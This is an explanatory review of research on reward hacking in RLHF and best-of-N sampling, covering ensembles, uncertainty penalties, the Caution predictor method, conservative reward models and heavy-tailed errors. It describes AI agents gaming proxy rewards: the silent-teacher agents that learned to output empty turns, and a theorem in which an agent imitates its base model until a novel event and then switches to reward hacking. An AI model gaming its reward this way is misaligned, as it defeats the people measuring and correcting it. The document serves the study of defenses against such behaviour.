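Best-of-N achieves 91% to 94% of the possible gain in each row. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated their limit for real models by reweighting 10,000 samples per prompt. These samples cannot represent responses much rarer than one in 10,000. They note that the estimates converge slowly at large divergences, so the result is most reliable for small and moderate N.

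This result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' criticism of best-of-N, which concerns regret measured in true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead compared average scores under the same reward model used to select the samples.

### Adjusting the base model's temperature

Soft best-of-N takes the base model's probabilities as they are. Wang and colleagues add a second setting, α, which changes how much those probabilities count. Their target policy gives each response a weight of

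b(y)^α · e^(r(y)/β).

With α = 1, this is the optimal policy under a KL penalty. A larger α gives more weight to responses that are likely under the base model, much as lowering the sampling temperature does. With α = 0, the base model's probabilities have no effect, and a negative α gives more weight to responses that are unlikely under the base model.

To approximate this policy, a program draws candidates from the base model, adds (α − 1) · ln b(y) to each candidate's r(y)/β, and then selects one as in soft best-of-N. If α is 1.5 and β is 1, a candidate that is 1,000 times less probable than another needs a score 3.5 points higher to have the same chance of selection. Long responses have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so for written answers Wang and colleagues divide the log-probability by the number of tokens.

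Wang and colleagues set α and β using a small set of questions with known answers. In one experiment, the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered multiple-choice science questions, guided by an artificial reward model that favoured the wrong answer at a chosen rate. They calibrated α and β on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. LLaVA alone got 63.4% right when sampling and 66.1% when always giving its most likely answer. The calibrated combination generally beat both LLaVA and the reward model. It relied almost entirely on an accurate reward model, but more on LLaVA when the reward model was mediocre.

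Unlike a fixed KL penalty, calibration thus adapts the amount of caution to the reward model's reliability. But each question had at most five possible answers, so there were no rare responses for a search to find. The experiment therefore tests whether calibration can handle a reward model that is often wrong, but not whether it can handle one that fails only on unfamiliar text.

The second experiment used solutions to GSM8K problems. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 candidates per problem, and the program scored each candidate with a weighted sum of its average log-probability per token under all four models. The table shows accuracy on 1,119 problems not used for calibration, averaged over different numbers of candidates. Calibrated selection takes the candidate with the highest weighted score, and the best-of-N column shows the best-performing version of best-of-N.

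| Model writing the candidates | Single sample | Best-of-N | Calibrated selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The calibrated weights did not always keep selection close to the model that generated the candidates. When Gemma generated them, the weight on its own probabilities was almost zero, and when Qwen2 did, the weight on its own was −2.4. In both cases most of the weight went to Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four models. For a weak base model, low probability was evidently a poor sign of a wrong answer, and penalizing it would have reduced accuracy.

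## Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

Best-of-N, quantilizers and divergence penalties limit how much more likely a response can become, but they take no account of what the response contains. A program can instead estimate how unreliable the reward model is on each response and lower that response's score accordingly:

adjusted reward = proxy reward − λ · uncertainty.

The search then maximizes the adjusted reward. Suppose a risky response scores 8 with an uncertainty of 3, and a safer one scores 6 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the risky response has the higher adjusted reward (6.5 versus 5.75), but with λ = 1, the safer one does (5.5 versus 5).

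The adjusted reward is a lower confidence bound, which the true reward probably exceeds. If errors are normally distributed and the uncertainty is their standard deviation, λ = 1.64 gives a bound that holds for 95% of responses. It is less likely to hold for the response that a search returns. Among 1,000 candidates, about 50 would have a true reward below their bound, and these have the most inflated adjusted rewards, which makes the search more likely to select them.

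### Ensembles of reward models

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is with an ensemble, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods. An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. In this example, A is a good response, while B and C are bad ones.

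| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B (one model overrates it) | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| C (all five overrate it) | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |

The mean ranks B above A, and the two cautious rules correct this. No rule corrects the error on C.

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the judge's labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer.

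Best-of-N sampling showed no reward hacking under either cautious rule, even with N as high as 12,500 (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats). Ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final true reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With that many wrong labels, simply averaging the ensemble's scores still led to reward hacking.

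In PPO training, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which greatly reduced true reward. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5 times when training on the mean, compared with 20% under a variance penalty. Training on the mean had evidently moved the policy towards responses that only some of the models overrated.

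### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 candidate responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue.

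Ensembles therefore benefited from separate pretraining. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models gave these win rates over the starting model, as judged by a still larger reward model:

| Reward used for best-of-N | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models from separate pretraining runs | 90.0% |

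The plain mean usually did about as well as any other rule in these tests, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out errors, not from pessimism. The models in an ensemble also need a common scale, because only the differences between a model's scores have meaning. If one model's scores were all 100 points higher than the others', it would never supply the lowest score, so it would have no influence when the lowest score is used. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training term that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

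Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that every reward model in the ensemble shared. Training an assistant for helpfulness raised the proportion of answers written as lists to about 50%, although only about 8% of those in the preference data were lists. Training for better summaries doubled their length and the amount of text they copied from the source. Training for factual summaries made them shorter and removed numbers. In each case, the individual reward models and the ensemble encouraged the same change.

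When every reward model in an ensemble gives a response the same wrong score, the variance is zero, so raising λ, the weight on the variance penalty, does not lower the score. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that dropout, which runs one model several times with random parts switched off, has the same weakness.

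The amount of reward hacking detected also depended on the judge. PaLM 2, a language model that had not learned from the preference data, detected more of it than the larger reward model trained on that data. A judge trained on the same data as the ensemble can share its errors and so give high scores to responses that exploit them.

### Cheaper ensembles and measures of distance

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which several small output layers share one large network, or in which each member has its own LoRA adapter. It cites a comparison in which the adapters worked better against reward hacking than the output layers. Another approach averages the parameters of several reward models into one, so scoring takes only as much compute as with a single model, but this gives no measure of disagreement.

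Uncertainty estimates still vary in quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested dropout, ensembles and conformal intervals, which use errors on held-out data to set the width of a range around each prediction. Keeping the predictions with the lowest estimated uncertainty generally gave better results than keeping a random selection, but performance varied across three preference datasets and several metrics. *RewardUQ* finds that a reward model's size and starting point matter most. It suggests that most earlier studies would have had better results if they had started from a model already tuned for scoring instead of a generic pretrained one.

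None of this solves the problem of shared errors. For that, a program needs to measure how far a response is from familiar text, even when all the scores agree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures this distance in the reward model's features, the numbers that the network computes from a response before producing a score. If h is a response's list of features, and ordinary responses have mean features μ and covariance Σ, the distance is

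√( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

This distance is measured in standard deviations rather than raw units. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 among ordinary responses. A response one unit above the mean on both is 10.05 standard deviations away, almost entirely because of the second feature, which normally varies little. The paper uses this distance as a pessimistic penalty during training.

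### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate unfamiliarity with a second network. Their method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity, in which a program trains a network to predict some property of each situation and rewards an agent for reaching situations where the prediction fails. Caution penalizes such failures instead. It works as follows:

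1. Freeze the reward model and take the features from one of its internal layers as the target, T.
2. Sample ordinary responses from the base model and train a small network, the predictor P, to reproduce their features. This requires prompts but no judgements of quality.
3. Draw N new responses and calculate each one's proxy reward and prediction error, ‖P − T‖², the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual features.
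4. Return the response with the highest value of proxy reward − λ · prediction error.

The predictor should be accurate on text like its training examples and inaccurate elsewhere. Measuring its error takes about as much compute as running the reward model, so this method needs less compute than a full ensemble.

Yu and colleagues rescale reward and error to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before combining them. They treat λ = 1 in their results as selection by prediction error alone, which implies a weighted average, (1 − λ) · reward − λ · error, instead of the formula in step 4. On that reading, λ = 0.8 gives the error four times the weight of the reward. A response two standard deviations above average in reward and one above average in error then scores 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and ranks below a response that is average in both.

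The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and a small OASST reward model. The predictor was trained on responses to GSM8K training questions, so the other two benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), were outside its training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Selection by | Best N | N = 512 |
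|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K | Caution (both) | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | Familiarity alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| MATH-500 | Caution (both) | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BigBench-Hard | Familiarity alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | Caution (both) | 18.5 | 11.0 |

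On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and beat best-of-N by 3.3 points, even at the best N for best-of-N. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy improved steadily with N, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. The 15.5% improvement they report compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at N = 512. When both are measured at N = 512, the gain is 9.6 points, or 13.4%.

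On the harder benchmarks, the familiarity score worked better alone than with the reward model. At N = 512 on BigBench-Hard, adding the reward model halved accuracy. So even when each response is judged separately, choosing λ still requires knowing how reliable the reward model is.

### Choosing what to predict, and how well

The standard form of this technique, random network distillation, uses a network with random parameters as the target. Yu and colleagues compared it with their own version on GSM8K. Accuracy at N = 512 was:

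| λ | Reward model's features as target | Random network as target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

A random network responds to arbitrary patterns in the text. Its features may change a lot between two equally good answers and hardly at all when an answer contains something that makes the reward model's score wrong. The reward model's features are closer to what determines its score, so an unusual value is a better sign that the score is wrong. Yu and colleagues did not try the features of an ordinary language model, so their experiment doesn't show whether the target has to come from the reward model or just has to represent meaning.

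A more accurate predictor can be worse at detecting unfamiliar responses. A predictor that copied the target perfectly would have no error on any text, so the penalty would disappear. Detection depends on the difference between the predictor's errors on familiar and unfamiliar responses. Predictors with the target's full architecture had a training error of 0.127 and gave 78.4% to 80.2% accuracy at N = 512. Simplified predictors had training errors of 0.242 to 0.281 and gave 81.3% to 82.2%. But among the simplified predictors, the one with the lowest error did best, so a poor fit is not an advantage in itself.

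Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified model. Each response is a list of normally distributed numbers. The true reward depends on some of them, and the reward model handles those correctly but also responds to others that are irrelevant. If s is the standard deviation of this irrelevant part of the score divided by that of the true reward, best-of-N achieves a fraction

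1/√(1 + s²)

of the highest average true reward that N samples allow, or 71% when s = 1. Caution's shortfall stays below a fixed limit as N grows, so its fraction approaches 100%.

The proof leaves out the main problem, which is that true reward can fall as N grows. In the proof's model, best-of-N's true reward keeps rising with N, as with the harmless noise in Gao and colleagues' analysis. The proof also assumes that the predictor has learned nothing about the irrelevant numbers. In the experiments, the predictor trained on samples from the same base model that wrote the candidates. It could therefore learn to predict any misleading pattern common in those samples, and caution would not penalize that pattern.

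### Are limits on the whole distribution too conservative?

Yu and colleagues argue that methods such as Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism, which penalizes χ² divergence from the base model, are too conservative because they treat all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. Huang and colleagues' results partly support this, since their method often did worse than best-of-N when the reward model was accurate.

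The direct comparison is limited to GSM8K and one weak reward model. Yu and colleagues report that caution limited the decline at large N better than the χ² penalty, soft best-of-N and a version that draws a random number of samples. Each of these combined with caution was about as stable as caution alone. But their list of settings doesn't include β for the χ² penalty, so it is unclear whether a better-tuned penalty would have matched caution.

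Caution's 3.3-point lead over best-of-N with the best choice of N is stronger evidence, since Huang and colleagues' method only roughly matched a well-tuned best-of-N. But caution also uses the reward model's features, while a χ² penalty uses only the scores, so the extra information could explain the lead even if the χ² penalty is not too conservative.

Format may explain much of the lead. The prompt required responses to end with four hash signs and the numerical answer. Yu and colleagues observe that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some don't end as required, and that the familiarity score filters those out. In one of their examples, caution moved a long, wrong response from the reward model's top rank out of 1,000 to 996th. In another, it moved a short, correct response from 976th to first. The three correct responses they print follow the required format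 and the three wrong ones don't, so we can't tell from these examples whether caution detects bad reasoning or just a missing answer line. A program that rejected responses without the answer line would be a useful comparison, but none of their baselines does this.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) build pessimism into the reward model. Each round of training uses best-of-N to select the responses that the current reward model scores highest. It then lowers their scores relative to those of ordinary responses, while keeping the model's predictions of the recorded preferences accurate. A response can therefore keep a high score only if lowering that score would contradict the preference data.

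Summaries chosen by best-of-N with this reward model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the original reward model. PPO also produced good summaries without a KL penalty, although the trained language model ended up far from the original one in KL divergence. This supports the view that distance is not harmful in itself. However, PPO's summaries were comparable to or better than those from DPO and two other methods that limit distance, so removing the limit may have gained little on this task.

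Yu and colleagues expect caution to work on safety tasks too, but did not test it on any. The ensemble experiments and those of Xu and colleagues measured general quality, not resistance to harmful requests. Results on mathematics may not carry over to safety tasks, because a harmful answer can be familiar. Under the attack that made Llama 3 comply with about 90% of harmful requests, compliance was the typical response. A predictor trained on responses to that attack would learn to treat compliance as familiar, and caution might then penalize refusals. Training the predictor on safe replies could have the opposite effect, but would require someone to choose those replies first.

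### Conservative reward models for factual accuracy

A reward model can also learn to give low scores to claims it can't check, with no separate estimate of uncertainty. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) apply this to the problem of models inventing facts. They argue that a model trained on examples beyond its knowledge can't learn the right answer to each, so it learns the best single guess for all of them and later makes the same guess on other unfamiliar questions.

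They tested this with reward models that judged whether answers to quiz questions were correct. When every unfamiliar training example was a correct answer, the reward model's scores for new unfamiliar answers moved towards 1, whether or not those answers were correct. When every unfamiliar training example was a wrong answer, the scores moved towards 0. The familiar examples were the same in both cases.

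For longer texts, overrating a response does more harm than underrating it. Suppose a true claim earns 2 points and a false one loses 3. Including a claim then raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. If the reward model mistakes false claims for true ones, the language model learns to invent more of them, whereas if it underestimates how likely a claim is to be true, the language model learns to leave the claim out.

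To get a reward model that errs on the low side, Kang and colleagues train it on text from the same pretrained model it is built on:

1. Tune the pretrained model for the task, such as writing biographies.
2. Have it respond to a set of prompts.
3. Label each response with its true reward.
4. Train the reward model, starting from the same pretrained model, on these labels.

On subjects that the pretraining data barely covers, the pretrained model's responses will mostly be wrong and get low rewards. The reward model has the same gaps in coverage, so it learns to associate unfamiliar claims with low scores.

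Kang and colleagues built such a reward model from Llama 2 7B, using FActScore, an automatic fact-checking system, for the labels. They also trained a standard reward model on responses that GPT-3.5 wrote to the same prompts. The standard model greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative one did not. They then used each reward model to train Llama 2 with PPO to write biographies and summaries of film and book plots. Training with the conservative reward model led to far fewer false claims and about as many true ones. When asked about the television series *Sam and Friends*, a model trained only on example texts invented a yellow dog and his owner Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model wrote that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

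The quiz experiments support the explanation well because only the unfamiliar examples changed. The biography and plot experiments are less clear because the conservative reward model was also trained on text more like the responses it would later score. RewardBench 2 found that mismatched reward models do worse in PPO, so a better match might explain some of the improvement. Kang and colleagues also note that their explanation covers completely unfamiliar subjects, while many real questions are partly familiar.

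## Reward hacking that stays within the limit

A model can stay within a limit on its distance from the base model and still hack the reward.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trace one cause to the base model. Developers want the new model to behave like the trusted people the base model learned to imitate, but a KL penalty measures the new model's distance from the base model. Suppose these people never take a certain action and the base model takes it 1% of the time. The base model still imitates them very well, with KL(people‖base) only 0.01 nats. If a new model takes the action half the time, its KL divergence is 1.6 nats from the base model but infinite from the people.

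A careful imitator reasonably allows that 1% because its training data is only a sample of what people do, which leaves their behavior in unfamiliar situations uncertain. It therefore gives some probability to many actions that no trusted person would take, and reinforcement learning can amplify that probability with a modest increase in KL divergence.

### A theorem about novel situations

Cohen and colleagues study an agent that acts over a long lifetime and keeps receiving new observations. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

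- The base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which mixes the predictions of all possible programs. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, and programs that predict the trusted people's actions well gain weight.
- A program can calculate the proxy reward for any history of actions and observations, and this reward lies between 0 and 1.
- An event E happens that has never happened before, and a short program can recognize it.

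The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program s in the mixture. Write a second program, s′, that copies s until E happens, then searches for a policy whose expected proxy reward exceeds a chosen target and follows that policy.
2. The program s′ is at most Δ bits longer than s. The extra bits describe E, the proxy reward, the target and the search. So s′ starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of s.
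3. Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.
4. When E happens, programs that now pursue high reward therefore hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The base model thus gives any sequence of future actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it. The log-ratio of the two probabilities never exceeds Δ · ln 2, so neither does the KL divergence.

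If Δ is 50, the limit is about 35 nats for the rest of the agent's life, or an average of 0.000035 nats per action over a million actions. (Cohen and colleagues state a looser limit, Δ/ln 2, but their proof supports Δ ln 2, which is used here.) The limit is the same even if the trusted people would never behave like the high-reward policy.

More training data hardly helps. As the record grows, the simplest event that is still new takes more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the arrival of step 10^100 is new when it happens and takes only a few characters to describe. An agent could imitate the base model until such an event, saving its KL budget, and then switch to reward hacking.

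The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. Such a policy is a safety problem only if near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues support that claim with earlier work on agents that take control of their own reward. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a real language model may not give meaningful weight to programs like s′. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalizes very careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about real systems as they become more careful.

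### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the base model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

A constant KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too weak to matter, but a penalty strong enough to stop that strategy prevented the agent from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues instead built the limit into the agent's network, with a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

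The agents learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and silent turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, the base model assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns.

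GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the transcript from the model with the smaller budget, counting the base model as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Smaller budget judged better | Smaller budget judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

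With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can do in every conversation something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, though they did not check the data. If they are right, the agent moved farther from human behavior than from the base model's, as the theory predicts.

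They also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Silence was about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget, although the average divergence per token had halved. They therefore advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

The experiment supports the claim that a small KL budget can allow a lasting switch to simple, unhelpful behaviour. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple in general. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for other reasons. The conversations also contained no unprecedented event, so the experiment doesn't show whether such switches use less of the KL budget in novel situations.

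### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that explain the trusted people's past actions well, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose three plausible models disagree about what a person would do next:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
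| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The imitator's action probabilities add up to 0.7, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it asks a person for help. If the set contains the correct model of the trusted people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then within b nats of the people. If they would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no policy with a finite KL budget can take it.

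The drawback is that there may be no policy close to this imitator. When the models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, so every policy that acts is infinitely far from it. The agent must then be allowed to stop and ask. An earlier theorem by Cohen and others shows that the sum of the cubes of the probability of asking is finite over all time, so this probability approaches zero. But a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition and still lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

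Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. An ensemble of language models could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the plausible explanations.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) instead change what the agent believes about rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a large negative reward, −L, is possible. After a long run of high rewards, it expects that a novel scheme could improve its rewards only slightly but might lead to −L. If L is 1,000, a 0.1% chance of that outcome lowers the scheme's expected reward by a full point.

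### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit can also fail because of errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward errors with heavy tails, where the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normally distributed errors have light tails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

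Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward within any KL limit above zero. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t. Responses above the threshold score at least t, so the average rises by about c or more. As t grows with c fixed, the policy produces these responses less and less often, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

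For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x ≥ 1, and is unrelated to true reward. The new model makes errors above t more common, with c = 10, and otherwise copies the base model.

| Threshold t | Probability of a larger error, base model | Probability of a larger error, new model | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
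| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 |

Average true reward is the same in every row. With c = 1,000 and a threshold of a million, a move of 0.03 nats raises proxy reward by 1,500. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a move of 0.02 nats could raise their average by at most 0.2.

With heavy tails, the formula for the KL-penalized optimum breaks down because Z, the total that should make the probabilities add up to one, is infinite. Training could then go in several directions. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, proxy reward and divergence would probably both keep growing, and true reward might grow too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence. Once average proxy reward is large, the most effective way to raise it further under a cap is to make the policy's rare hacks more extreme,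 and undoing improvements in ordinary responses can free up the divergence this requires.

### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat were close to a normal distribution. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores were also close to normal, but the result for Starling was ambiguous.

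An adversarial search for strings that Starling scores highly found none that scored more than 1.9 points above Llama's average. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. Returning it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise average proxy reward by about 0.02, so the string is useless for this kind of hack.

This is limited evidence against heavy tails in these two models. A sample of 16,000 replies reveals little about replies that occur once in a million attempts or less often, and the adversarial search examined a tiny fraction of all possible strings. Both reward models are also small and old by current standards. Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may have heavy tails because many real-world quantities do.

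Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true reward, true reward keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens. They doubt that real errors are unrelated to true reward, and think a relationship between the two explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

In one of their examples, true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero. They have a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses, meaning those with a true reward between −1 and 1, and all other responses have no error. About one response in 800 is mediocre but has a proxy reward above 6, while only one in a billion has a true reward that high. A search for very high scores therefore finds mediocre responses, even though every error is light-tailed.

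### Strict offline training followed by online training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a stricter constraint during offline training led to more reward hacking during later online training. They first trained three copies of Qwen3-14B offline, using DPO on recorded preferences with β set to 0.310, 1.000 or 2.379. They then trained each copy online with reinforcement learning on GSM8K mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three small reward models, and the true reward was the proportion of correct answers.

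They divide each reward by its size at the start of online training, then subtract the true reward from the proxy reward. They measure damage by summing the positive values of this gap over the run. The total was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. In their explanation, strict offline training makes the model's responses less varied, the reward models disagree more on those responses, and online training exploits this disagreement.

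The measure has a serious problem. The gap was negative for most of training, so true reward had grown more than proxy reward relative to its starting value. This is the opposite of reward hacking, although Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as the proxy overestimating true performance. The totals therefore depend on the minority of steps with a positive gap.

In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million, which suggests a division by almost zero. The formula adds roughly 0.0000001 to the starting reward to avoid dividing by zero. A run that got no correct answers in its first batch and later got 36% right would produce a gap of about this size. The size of the gap may therefore depend more on a run's first batch than on its reward hacking.

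The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of offline training. The online stage penalized moving away from the offline model, with a weight proportional to the offline β. Before an adjustment for each batch, the online penalty was therefore almost eight times as strong for the strictest model as for the loosest. A stronger penalty should reduce reward hacking, so this difference doesn't explain the result.

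Their other measurements give the explanation little support. After offline training, the three models had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their next tokens are, at 0.81 to 0.82. The strictest model's entropy rose slightly during online training instead of collapsing. One of the paper's propositions is that entropy cannot rise as β rises, but the conclusion of its proof is that entropy cannot fall. The proof's conclusion is more natural, since a larger β keeps a model closer to the base model. The strictest model's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the loosest model's, contrary to the paper's conclusion that strict training pushes responses away from that data. However, disagreement among the reward models did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09.

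Sahoo and colleagues report no error bars and claim a statistically significant trend from three settings. Three unrelated results would rise in the same order by chance one time in six, so the order alone can't meet the usual significance threshold of one in 20. They tested one family of models on one task and took the online training problems from the GSM8K test set. They acknowledge the small number of settings and call for a broader study. The paradox is still a hypothesis, and a better test would hold the online penalty fixed, repeat each setting several times and report both rewards without rescaling.

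### Other divergences, bounded rewards and early stopping

A different divergence can solve the problem of heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, which for a new model π, a base model b and an order α above 1 is

1/(α − 1) · ln Σ π(y) · (π(y)/b(y))^(α−1).

For α = 2, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C, calculated for the new model, so limiting it also limits the χ² divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, it rises from 9.2 nats to 11.5 and then 13.8 as the threshold increases, while the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit bounds the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, higher orders kept proxy and true reward closer together than a KL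 penalty did. Some of these experiments added the heavy tails artificially, so they show that the method works when heavy tails are present, but not how often they occur.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose the penalty separately for each prompt. They estimate the shape of the score distribution from the sampled responses, then select a response using a rule intermediate between those of the KL and χ² penalties. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human preference tests. However, their scores lie between 0 and 1, and they use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. The problem Kwa and colleagues describe involves extreme scores, which cannot occur on a bounded scale.

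Changing the divergence doesn't solve the problem of imitation. In Cohen and colleagues' proof, no sequence of actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely under the high-reward policy as under the base model, so the Rényi divergence of every order is also at most Δ · ln 2. They show that total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of responses, is worse than KL divergence. With a limit of 0.01, a policy can move 1% of its probability to the response with the highest proxy reward, however rare that response is under the base model. This would be unsafe even if the base model imitated people perfectly.

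A LessWrong commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that a response has to look normal both token by token and in summary. A summary of the silent teacher's lesson would probably look strange even though each blank line was likely. The commenter noted that the idea would need testing.

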